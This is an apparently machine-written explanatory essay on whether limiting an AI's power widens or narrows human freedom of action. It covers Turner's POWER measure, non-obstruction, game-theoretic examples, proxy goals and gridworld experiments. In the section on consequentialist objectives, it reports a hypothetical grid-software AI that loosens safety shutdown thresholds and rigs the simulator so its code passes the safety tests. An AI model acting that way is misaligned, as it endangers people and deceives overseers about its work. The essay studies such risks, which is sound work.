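# When limiting an AI's power widens or narrows what people can do

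## What counts as an AI's power, a restriction and human freedom of action

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems limit them in many ways, such as withholding passwords and payment cards, blocking certain actions, capping spending, and keeping an off switch within reach. They usually do this for safety, since a system with fewer options has fewer ways to do harm. But limits on an AI also change what the people around it can do. Some leave people freer to pursue their own goals, while others take away help or protection that people had come to depend on.

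Restricting an AI can protect what people are able to do or reduce it, as two invented cases show. In the first, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy a chemical that hospitals also need to make a drug. Without a limit, the agent buys the whole stock. A cap on its purchases leaves enough on the market for the hospitals to go on making the drug. In the second, a man who cannot move his hands uses his computer by telling an AI assistant what he wants, and the assistant moves the pointer and types for him. A rule against AI systems controlling a pointer or keyboard, perhaps written to prevent fraud, leaves him unable to send an email.

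Human freedom of action here means how well people could achieve a wide range of goals they might have, not only their current one. The range matters because people change their minds and nobody can fully write down what people want.

### POWER, attainable utility and empowerment

The most developed formal measure comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with most goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because handcuffs get in the way of most goals. The authors work with Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states, picks an action in each one, and collects a reward that depends on the state. A goal is then a reward function R, a list giving the reward for every state. For each goal there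 is a best plan, and V\* stands for the total reward which that plan earns from state s onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. POWER, in capitals, averages this over a distribution of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of ( V\*(s, γ) − R(s) )

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

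Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and remain there can get the higher of two rewards, so its POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues also include a case where the neighbouring state always sends the agent straight back. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is one half. The second option adds less POWER in this case because the agent can collect its reward only every other step.

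The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much POWER falls when someone loses an option. The best of n such random rewards averages n/(n + 1), so going from two options to one lowers POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, while going from a hundred to ninety-nine lowers it by only about 0.0001. The man with the AI assistant is close to having two options, and a colleague with two working hands is closer to having a hundred, so a rule that barely affects most users can do him serious harm.

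POWER depends on which goals are averaged, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only goal considered is to be in the dead-end state, that state has the highest POWER. Their theorems address this by showing that, for most distributions over goals, a state has at least as much POWER as another if it offers a copy of everything the other offers and more. That helps when one set of options contains a copy of the other, but most real restrictions add some options and remove others. The effect on POWER may then depend on the distribution, so anyone making a claim about human POWER should state which distribution they used.

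V\* also assumes that people plan perfectly, which they don't. Attainable utility is the expected payoff that a person with their actual skill could get for one particular goal, given how the AI behaves. If the goal is to paint the walls blue, the attainable utility is what that person's best effort at painting them would yield with this AI in the world. The same AI can therefore ruin an ordinary person's plans and hardly affect those of someone much cleverer. Averaging attainable utility over a distribution of goals gives a working version of human POWER, and this is the version that matters once an AI shares the environment.

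Empowerment is an alternative measure from information theory that doesn't depend on any goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it in the standard way, as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes some number of steps later. Mutual information, measured in bits, is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has two bits of empowerment. If all four actions lead to the same state, it has none.

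POWER and empowerment usually rise and fall together, but one can be high while the other is zero. Suppose an heiress's staff know her so well that they always serve the dinner she would most enjoy. There are four possible dinners, and each is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to her. She gets the best of the four every night, so her POWER with respect to dinner is 4/5. Nothing she does affects which dinner arrives, so her empowerment is zero. A neighbour who cooks for himself from the same four recipes also has POWER of 4/5, but his empowerment is two bits.

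The example needs two qualifications. First, if the heiress has to ask for her dinner, asking is an action that determines what arrives, so she also has two bits. Second, the original definition of POWER holds the workings of the world fixed while the goal varies, so including staff who respond to unspoken wishes extends the definition. The extension is worth making because an AI that anticipates its user could put the user in the same position, with no drop in measured POWER until the help stopped.

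Empowerment can also miss differences in control. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes two states with equal empowerment at every time horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. From that state, the agent can secure a reward along the way and, independently, another at the end. Empowerment misses this difference because it measures only control over where the agent is after a given number of steps. The paper suggests that measuring influence over whole paths might fix this, but prefers POWER because it already builds on the value an agent can obtain. POWER seems the right choice for questions about people's goals, with empowerment as a check for dependence like the heiress's.

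### Power to and power over

POWER measures "power to". Alex Turner, the first author of the POWER paper, defended that reading on the podcast AXRP partly by pointing to French, where *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". In politics, "power" often means power over other people instead, and the zero-sum intuition that whatever the AI gains, people must lose comes from this sense.

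RSA's *Who's got the power?* (2012) illustrates the two senses with a mountain marathon run in pairs. Only one pair can come first, so the power to win is power over the other runners. A pair that only hopes to finish unhurt can succeed without anyone else losing.

Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds both the zero-sum and variable-sum ideas of power in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, which allows one man to gain power without another losing any. In *Elements of Law*, he describes power as the excess of one man's power above another's. Power defined this way always sums to zero, because A's excess over B equals B's shortfall against A.

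Power over others is zero-sum by definition when it means superiority or victory, but not in the wider sense that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957. In Dahl's sense, A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A good teacher has that kind of power, and the pupil gains from it. Read also cites David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations, who points out that two states can each become more able to influence the other at the same time. In *Transforming Power*, Chambers (2006) similarly argues that the powerful can use power over others to empower them. So the fact that an AI influences people is not enough to show whether they have lost anything.

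*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation on whether everyone's power could rise together, argues that this is possible in principle if power means the capacity to carry out an intention, and at least approachable in practice. Its title names three practical obstacles. In the case of the chemical, the obstacle is scarcity. Desire is a subtler obstacle, because some people want status, fame or a better car than their neighbour's, and they can achieve such goals only at someone else's expense. If the distribution of human goals contains many of this sort, POWER starts to behave like a zero-sum quantity, even though nothing in the formula makes it one.

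Read also warns that total power can rise while most people lose. His example comes from the sociologist Michael Mann, who argued that the first states, around 3000 BC, greatly increased collective power but left the average person worse off. A claim about "human" power therefore has to specify which humans. But Read also rejects the standard that an increase counts only if everyone gains or at least nobody loses, which would rule out every reform and protect every existing regime.

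### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is anything that removes or penalises options an AI would otherwise have. Restrictions differ in what they act on.

Some restrictions, such as the pointer rule or a block on sending messages or running code, remove actions. Others remove resources such as money, computing time or, in the chemical case, physical stock, so the AI may still do the same kinds of thing, but less of them. A designer can also leave every option open but lower the AI's score whenever it gains power or changes its own ability to pursue other goals. The AI may still take such an option if its task rewards it enough. Finally, people can keep an override, meaning the ability to stop, correct or redirect the AI. An override forbids no particular action in advance, but it takes away the AI's freedom to carry on when people intervene.

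A single product may combine all of these. The purchasing agent could have a spending cap, a ban on exclusive contracts, a penalty for building up stock and a manager who can cancel its orders. Each would affect the hospitals differently, and describing the agent only as "less powerful" would leave out most of this.

### Non-obstruction

Turner has also proposed a test for whether an AI gets in people's way, which he calls non-obstruction. Choose a set S of goals that people might have. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if switching it on lowers attainable utility for no goal in S, compared with leaving it off:

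attainable utility for P with the AI on ≥ attainable utility for P with the AI off, for every goal P in S

The test depends only on actual effects, not intentions, so it applies to a calculator as well as to an advanced agent. It doesn't specify which goals to include in S. One would normally exclude goals such as torture, and the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, because running any AI makes that goal impossible.

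Turner illustrates the test with a small game. A person decides whether to switch an AI on. If the AI stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If the AI is on, it chooses the outcome, and its options also include pancakes, which the person could not get alone. Suppose a person's favourite outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The attainable utilities are as follows.

| Person's favourite | AI off | AI on, picks pancakes | AI on, picks donuts | AI on, picks dogs |
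|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every version of the AI obstructs somebody. For example, the version that picks pancakes helps people who want pancakes but fails everyone else. With equal weight on the three goals, human POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when the AI is switched on, even though the AI can reach more outcomes than the person can. It falls because what happens no longer depends on what the person wants.

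An AI can avoid this without knowing the person's goal by leaving the person in control of the outcome. If the AI in the game offered all three options and let the person choose, every entry in its column would be 1. Turner regards this as the main reason for wanting AI systems that people can correct. People know their own goals better than the AI does, and a system that accepts correction lets them act on that knowledge.

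If an AI is non-obstructive for every goal in S, human POWER does not fall, however those goals are weighted. The reverse does not hold, because POWER is an average and can rise even when people become less able to achieve some of the goals. The dispute over the test centres on this difference.

### The baseline problem

The test's verdict depends on the "AI off" column, which is its baseline. A baseline is the situation with which one compares a restriction or an AI, and a bad choice can produce absurd verdicts. Suppose that, if this AI stays off, a hostile AI will soon arrive and kill everyone. Attainable utility with the AI off is then close to zero for nearly every goal, so an AI that kills everyone itself passes the test because it lowers none of those values by much.

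Turner's answer is to read the comparison sensibly. One can limit the imagined alternative to a short period, such as a month of people pursuing their goals by their own efforts, or compare the AI with an ordinary state of affairs, such as the world of the early twenty-first century. His reason for preferring a fixed reference point like the second is that small losses can add up. Suppose companies switch on one AI after another, each built to maximise clicks on advertisements, and each makes it slightly harder for people to get what they want. People end up losing a great deal, even though the last system changes little compared with the moment before it. A weak but helpful AI switched on at this point also passes, though it restores almost nothing. The whole loss is clear only in a comparison with the world before the first system.

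Comparing against a fixed reference point mixes the effect of one AI with the effects of everything else that has changed since then. That may be acceptable for judging an era, but it is less useful for deciding whether to impose or lift a particular rule.

Similar trouble arises with technical methods that penalise an AI for changing things relative to doing nothing. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, raised an example from Victoria Krakovna's work. A robot opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. If "doing nothing" means doing nothing once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot is penalised for closing the door and leaves it open. If the baseline is instead a world in which the robot did nothing from the start, an AI that cures cancer has a reason to undo its own success. In Filan's version of this worry, the AI kills as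 many people as cancer would have killed. Turner said he knew of no clean way to separate the two kinds of case.

### Does non-obstruction lock in existing advantages?

Even with a sensible baseline, requiring that an AI leave no goal worse off can stop it from preventing serious mistakes. A published critique of non-obstruction argues that people without the AI would be better at achieving some goals than others. They might build another powerful system, aim it at the wrong target and, in the critic's example, accidentally create a paradise for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Attainable utility for that one goal would then be enormous with the AI off. A non-obstructive AI would have to match it, so it could not steer people towards a future that would be far better for almost every other goal. It might not even be allowed to warn them, if the warning would lead them to change course. The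 critic thought the AI could even take irreversible steps to secure the mistake, because people would later want to undo it.

The test ranks an AI that adds 1 for a single goal and nothing for the rest above one that subtracts 1 for a single goal and adds 10 for each of the others, although few people would choose the first AI.

Turner agreed that the test would lock in any such peaks and that one can do better, most simply by building AI that empowers people broadly. For example, an AI that gives its user a large sum of money and then shuts itself off helps with a goal and, usually, with its opposite. But he doubted that the default situation is so lopsided, because he expected people to find reasonable ways of pursuing many different goals. He also insisted that non-obstruction is a way of understanding what people want from AI, and that nobody should program it into a system as a rule.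 After further discussion, he suggested a margin under which the AI should preserve, for example, at least 98 per cent of the attainable utility for every goal. The critic accepted that this would deal with the likely cases.

The margin works only when losses are small relative to what people had. If the baseline value is 100, a loss of 1 leaves 99 per cent and the AI passes. If the baseline value is 10, the same loss leaves 90 per cent and the AI fails, however much the other goals gain. This resembles Read's complaint about demanding that everyone gain, but applies to goals instead of people. An average over goals avoids this problem, but a huge gain on one goal can hide losses on many. Human POWER is therefore the better overall measure of a restriction's effect, provided one also looks at attainable utility for the goals and people that lose.

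The effect of a restriction can now be written down. Fix a group of people, a distribution of goals and a baseline. Then:

change in human POWER = average over goals P of ( attainable utility for P with the restricted AI − attainable utility for P in the baseline )

For the man who cannot use his hands, the pointer rule makes this number negative if the baseline is the unrestricted assistant. If the baseline is no assistant at all, the number is zero, because the rule returns him to where he would have been. For the hospitals, the purchasing cap makes the number positive against an unrestricted agent, but the number may be slightly negative against no agent, since even a capped buyer takes some of the chemical. Any restriction should therefore be assessed by whether taking an option from the AI raises or lowers human POWER against the stated baseline.

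## Opposed goals and scarce resources

When a person and an AI play a game in which they want exactly opposite things, or one in which they want the same thing, a short argument shows whether restricting the AI can widen or narrow what the person can do. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and there the effect depends on which option the AI loses.

### Opposite goals and identical goals

In a constant-sum game, the parties' payoffs add up to the same total, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, a person and an AI each show heads or tails. The person gets 1 if the coins match, the AI gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. The person can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by choosing at random, however clever the AI is.

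Removing one of the AI's actions never lowers this guarantee. Write u(x, a) for the person's expected payoff when the person follows plan x and the AI takes action a. Each plan has a worst case, and the guarantee is the best of these worst cases:

guarantee = max over plans x of ( min over AI actions a of u(x, a) )

Suppose a rule takes away one of the AI's actions and leaves it at least one other. Each of the person's plans then faces fewer possible AI actions, so its minimum stays the same or rises. The guarantee is the best of these minimums, so it also stays the same or rises. If the AI in matching pennies can no longer show tails, the person can show heads every time, and the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1.

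The argument doesn't depend on the goals being opposite, so it holds in any game. Opposite goals matter because they make the guarantee equal to what the person gets. In a constant-sum game, an AI that maximises its own payoff also minimises the person's. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, the person therefore gets exactly the guaranteed amount. In *Exercise Sheet 2*, Nebel, Mattmüller and colleagues (2016) set students the same result from the restricted player's side, that deleting one of a player's strategies in a zero-sum game cannot raise that player's equilibrium payoff.

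Restricting an AI can put a person at a disadvantage when the AI works for them in a contest with somebody else. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (2026) models a game in which one competitor has an extra, stronger move. In its example, every move the other competitor would sensibly play loses more often than it wins. If a restriction took such a move away from only one person's AI, that person would be in the weaker position.

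When the person and the AI have identical goals, they receive the same payoff from each combination of their actions. Removing an AI action removes some combinations and adds none, so the best possible payoff cannot rise. It falls if all the best combinations included the removed action.

In practice, a person and an AI may fail to find the best combination of actions. Suppose a robot brings a parcel to a building with two doors, and the resident must meet it but cannot contact it. Both get 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. If each picks at random, they meet half the time. If a rule bars the robot from the back door, and the resident knows this, they always meet at the front. The rule doubles the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, although the best possible payoff was already 1.

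### Partly overlapping goals

The trust game has elements of both extremes. A person chooses whether to invest with an AI. If they do, the AI can return a share of the proceeds or keep everything.

| What happens | Person's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Person does not invest | 1 | 1 |
| Person invests, AI returns a share | 2 | 2 |
| Person invests, AI keeps everything | 0 | 3 |

An AI with both options would keep everything, because it would get 3 instead of 2. The person foresees this and doesn't invest, so both get 1. If a rule removes "keep", the person can safely invest and both get 2. A rule that removes "return" also takes away one option, but investing is still a mistake, so both stay at 1.

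Removing "return" harms the person if something already restrains the AI. Suppose a penalty of 1.5 lowers the AI's payoff for keeping the money to 1.5. The AI now prefers to return a share, so the person invests and gets 2. Removing "return" then lowers the person's payoff back to 1. The person's guaranteed payoff is 1 both before and after the removal, as the general argument requires, but the person had been getting more than the guarantee.

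Losing an option can even strengthen the AI. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a version in which both drivers get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If one driver is an AI that cannot dare, the person does best to dare and gets 5. If the AI cannot swerve, the person does best to swerve and gets 1, while the AI gets 5. A delivery robot that cannot reverse has a similar advantage over the people it meets in a narrow corridor.

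The two drivers may disagree about the baseline, since each may expect the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for joint commitments that benefit both sides whatever they expect. Their method replaces the original game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In their example, a payoff of v becomes v/2 + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2 instead of −9, swerving alone gives 3 instead of 1, and daring alone still gives 5. These payoffs are possible because one driver has a further move, conceding, which nobody would normally choose but which creates a larger total to share.

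Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also sell bets on the outcome to outsiders, such improvements exist for essentially every game that isn't constant-sum. The result assumes that the players can make binding commitments, which people and AI systems may be unable to do. Still, it suggests that agreements that benefit both sides are possible far more often than a zero-sum view implies.

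Restricting only one side does not always lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no commitment by one player alone leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If an AI can only cooperate, a self-interested person defects against it. That person gains, but whoever the AI represents loses and has a reason to switch to an unrestricted AI.

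The outcome may be better if some people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate with anyone they trust to do the same. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population that includes such people. Without AI, everyone defects if conditional cooperators are too rare. With AI, everyone chooses between a system that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and others can see the choice. Choosing the restricted system could assure conditional cooperators that its user will cooperate, though it also exposes the user to people who defect regardless.

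An option can affect outcomes even when nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulates markets in which two parties choose AI models to bargain, negotiate or persuade for them, and a regulator chooses the market rules. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, making another model available often changed the equilibrium outcome or the regulator's choice. In some cases neither party ended up using the new model, but its availability led the regulator to change the rules, and one party gained while the other lost. So a designer cannot assume that removing an option the AI never uses is harmless.

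Working out which removals would help can be difficult in general. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) find that two players who take turns giving up actions can reach good outcomes that one player's commitment alone would not produce. But deciding whether players can reach a given outcome by removing whole actions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Disarmament Games With Resource* adds that disarmament usually removes a resource, and with it every strategy that needs the resource. Cutting the AI's budget in the trust game could work this way if the AI returns money through the same payment system it would use to move money out of the investor's reach.

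### When POWER adds up to a constant

The arguments so far concern one fixed goal for each side. Jacob Stavrianos, in a post written under Alex Turner's mentorship, extended POWER to several players who may each have a range of goals. In his model, each player draws a goal at random, and all players then act at the same time. Let σ stand for everyone's strategies, where a strategy specifies what a player does for each goal. A player's POWER is then what that player could get, on average over goals, if everyone else stuck to their strategies:

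POWER(i, σ) = average over i's goals of ( the highest expected reward i could get by choosing i's own action )

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to c whatever their goals and actions. The theorem is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof takes three steps. For any goal, the highest expected reward available to a player is at least as large as the expected reward from what the player actually does. Averaging over goals, each player's POWER is therefore at least that player's actual expected reward. Adding up over players gives

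sum of POWER(i, σ) ≥ sum of actual expected rewards = c

The two sides are equal only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which in this model means that no player could do better by acting differently, whichever goal that player has.

Matching pennies has c = 1, and three pairs of strategies show how the sum behaves.

| Person shows heads | AI shows heads | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Sum |
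|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the person shows heads 80 per cent of the time, the AI could win 80 per cent of the games by always showing tails, but it is winning only half. The AI's POWER includes the extra 0.3 that it could take from the person. The person's POWER includes the same 0.3, because the AI hasn't taken it yet, so the sum counts it twice. Once both sides play well, there are no mistakes left to exploit and the double counting disappears.

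If the players are in equilibrium both before and after a restriction, the person gains as much POWER as the AI loses. Away from equilibrium, one side can lose POWER without the other gaining any. Suppose both players always show heads and the AI then learns to choose at random. The AI's POWER stays at 1, since it depends on how the person plays, but the person's falls from 1 to 0.5. An AI can therefore reduce human POWER by becoming more skilful, even if it gains no new options.

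One reader objected that the theorem only formalised the obvious point that in a constant-sum game, better play by one side leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he had wrongly expected total POWER to be constant in every such game, however badly people played, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He also valued a proof that used the same idea of power as the earlier single-agent results. After rereading the argument, the reader realised he had confused a player's POWER with the player's chance of winning, and he thought somewhat better of the work.

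The theorem has a more serious limit when applied to human freedom of action, because it requires rewards to add up to c for every combination of goals. In a two-player game where the AI has one fixed goal, this is possible only if the person also has one fixed goal, the exact opposite of the AI's. But human freedom of action covers many possible goals, and no single AI goal can be the opposite of all of them. If an AI makes people less able to achieve almost any goal, the more likely reason is that it takes something almost every goal requires.

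Stavrianos expected a looser version of the result to hold more widely, in which one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. He calls this power-scarcity. He also suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as in their best case. The example of the robot and the resident shows that this requires coordination. If both choose doors at random, each has POWER of 1/2, although each could have 1 if the other reliably used the front door. Turner has since warned that the post treats rewards as if they were an AI's goals, which he now considers a mistake about how training works. The mathematics still holds for whatever payoffs the players actually pursue, but nobody can identify an AI's payoffs just by looking at its training rewards.

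### Fixed stocks and fixed payoffs

People often call a situation zero-sum because there is a fixed amount of something, such as money, land or seats in a parliament. As *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* explains, game theory uses the term for payoffs, which measure how much the players value each outcome. The total payoff can therefore vary even when the amount of a resource is fixed.

Suppose a person and an AI have 10 units of a resource to divide, and each values x units at √x. If they fight and each has an even chance of taking everything, each has an expected payoff of √10/2, or about 1.58. If they split the resource evenly, each gets √5, or about 2.24. Both do better by splitting even though the total is fixed, so the game is not zero-sum. Their interests still conflict over how to divide the resource, since a sixth unit for the AI leaves only four for the person.

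Adding up payoffs is also a poor test, because the units of each player's payoff are arbitrary. Writing Alice's winnings in matching pennies as 100 instead of 1 means the sum is no longer constant, but it gives neither player a reason to play differently. The essay proposes calling a game completely adversarial if every outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. It also endorses a reader's suggestion to name the resource, as in "zero-sum in political power", which avoids implying that every gain for one person is a loss for another.

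The distinction matters for restrictions because people's needs have limits. In the chemical example, suppose the market has 10 tonnes and the hospitals need 3. An AI agent that buys 9 tonnes leaves them 2 tonnes short, and capping its purchases at 7 leaves them enough. Lowering the cap to 5 leaves the manufacturer with 2 tonnes less and doesn't help the hospitals, which already have what they need. Rivalry, where one party's use prevents another's, existed only for the last 3 tonnes.

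### Goals that leave something out

An AI can compete with people for resources even if they designed its goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people want more of, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of all of them. The designers give the AI a proxy goal, a stand-in for what people want that includes only some of the attributes. If the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the goal includes.

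An invented example shows when limiting an AI's power helps. A city divides 10 units of money between roads and parks, and its residents' utility is √roads + √parks. The city now spends 2 on roads and 8 on parks. It asks an AI to improve the roads, and the AI does so by moving money out of parks.

| Units moved | Roads | Parks | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
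| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The best limit is 3 units. With a limit between 3 and 6, residents still end up better off than at the start, but they lose some of the possible gain. With a limit above 6, they would have been better off without the AI. A total ban on moving money is safe but gives up the whole improvement. The best limit depends on the starting point. If the city had begun with 5 on each, the best limit would have been zero.

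Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some worlds the loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the city, the parks budget cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. If utility were the sum of the logarithms of the two budgets, it would fall without limit as the parks budget approached zero.

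The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but include only two of these in its goal. Whichever two they choose, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

One remedy is to forbid the AI to change anything its goal does not mention. Any progress on the goal then makes people better off, but the designers would need to protect attributes they may not have thought of. The rule can also leave the AI with nothing to do. The city has already allocated its whole budget, so an AI that is forbidden to change the parks cannot improve the roads.

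Another approach is to let the AI work for a while and then change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much utility changes for a small change in the attribute, divided by how much of the constraint that change uses up. In the city, the sensitivity of roads is 0.35 at the start and that of parks is 0.18, so moving money to roads is worthwhile. When each has 5 units, their sensitivities are equal, and the AI should stop. They prove that a goal made up of the most sensitive attributes leads to improvement near the starting point, provided the AI doesn't waste resources. People then have to update the goal before the AI moves too far, which requires limiting how fast it can change things.

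Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a highly capable AI pursuing a fixed, imperfect goal may do much more harm than an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. The ignorant agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. In their example of a capable AI, one that manages software for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests.

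The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about human preferences that a safe goal must contain. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and it is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A chance of at most one in a million therefore multiplies the requirement by at least a million. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. A second version allows learning within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's preferences surely have more structure than that, so the requirement may be much lower in practice.

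A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, supports partial limits. However little information the goal can contain, there is some goal and some degree of constraint for which the AI does better than the ignorant agent. The only condition, a mild one, is that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right constraint, and the city could calculate its limit of 3 only because it knew the residents' utility exactly.

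### Misaligned goals without rivalry

All the harm in the city comes from the shared budget. Turner isolates the role of rivalry with an imaginary universe split into two halves. People live in the left half, and a powerful AI operates in the right. People specify the AI's goal before the halves separate, and after that nothing in one half can affect the other. The AI's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two halves:

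AI's payoff = payoff from the left half + payoff from the right half

The AI can't change the first term, so that term is the same for every action it compares. The AI chooses whatever does best in the right half, and it has no reason to take power from people or kill them, even if its goal is badly wrong.

Misalignment is still a problem in this universe because people may care about what happens in the right half, and an AI with an incomplete goal will probably use it poorly. Restricting the AI could therefore lead to an outcome that people like better or worse, but it would not change what they can do in their own half. Turner also sets aside the possibility that an AI that reasons differently about decisions might commit in advance to making things worse for people unless its demands are met. A lack of physical contact therefore doesn't rule out every kind of threat.

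Real AI systems share electricity, money, land and computer networks with people, so an AI can get in people's way even if it is indifferent to them. Experiments that give agents unrelated goals in a shared environment test how often this happens.

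## Unrelated goals in a shared environment

Two agents can get in each other's way even when their goals are not opposed. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured this effect between a simulated human and a simulated AI in a gridworld, a small board on which each agent moves one cell at a time. When the two had unrelated goals, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. Their payoffs did not add up to a constant, so the theorem about constant-sum games cannot explain the pattern.

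### How the experiments work

Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do, so that people would seem to stand still while it learned. Their procedure builds in this difference:

1. The human learns alone. The experimenters draw a random goal for the human and compute the best policy for it, meaning a rule that gives a move for every situation. The AI is on the board but moves at random.
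2. They freeze the human's policy.
3. They draw a goal for the AI and compute its best policy against the frozen human.
4. They calculate how much reward each agent collects from every starting situation and average this over many pairs of goals.

The result is a two-agent version of POWER. For the human it is

human POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over pairs of goals of ( V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s) )

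where R_H is the human's reward and V_H is the total discounted reward that the frozen policy earns once the AI has optimised. The AI's POWER has the same form. V_H is usually lower than the best the human could do, because the human prepared for an AI that moved at random.

A state is a pair of positions, one for the human and one for the AI. Each pair has its own random reward between 0 and 1, so the human may like standing in a corner while the AI is in the middle but dislike it once the AI moves. In the first experiments, the agents can share a cell and cannot block each other, so they affect each other only through these rewards.

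### Nine cells

The smallest board is three cells by three, which gives 81 pairs of positions. With identical goals, the two agents had the same POWER at every pair, so the POWER correlation was 1. This follows from the set-up, since both agents move at the same time and always collect the same reward.

Less obviously, the human had more POWER when the AI stood in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than when their positions were reversed (0.9139). The centre is useful because every other cell is at most two steps away, and the AI could make better use of it because its policy took account of the human's. The difference is less than 1 per cent and might disappear if the human could also learn.

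With unrelated goals, the human had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI stood in a corner, and less when both stood in the centre. The AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5, so a linear relationship between them accounts for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the human's POWER. Much of the rest presumably comes from where the human stood.

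To create goals between these extremes, the experimenters in effect give the AI exactly the human's goal with probability β and an unrelated goal otherwise, which makes the goal correlation β. As β increases, the POWER correlation rises from −0.5, reaches zero when β is about 0.2, and ends at 1. So on this board, when the AI has only a small chance of sharing the human's goal, positions that are good for the AI still tend to be bad for the human.

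### The maze

In a companion post about a single agent, Harris found that the most useful positions depend on how far ahead the agent plans. A short-sighted agent in a maze has about the same POWER at every junction, because only the next step or so matters to it. A far-sighted agent has the most POWER near the middle of the maze. Harris thought several far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few positions.

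The two-agent maze has 31 open cells, so there are 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo gave the agents unrelated goals throughout and set γ to 0.1 for short-sighted agents and 0.99 for far-sighted ones. They then repeated the experiments with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. The POWER correlations were as follows.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
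| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share cells, planning further ahead made the correlation less negative, the opposite of what Harris's hint would suggest. The concentration of POWER in a few central cells doesn't by itself make competition worse, at least if two agents can use those cells at once.

The ban on sharing had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they stand next to each other, because each blocks one of the other's moves. Their common interest in keeping apart brings the correlation closer to zero.

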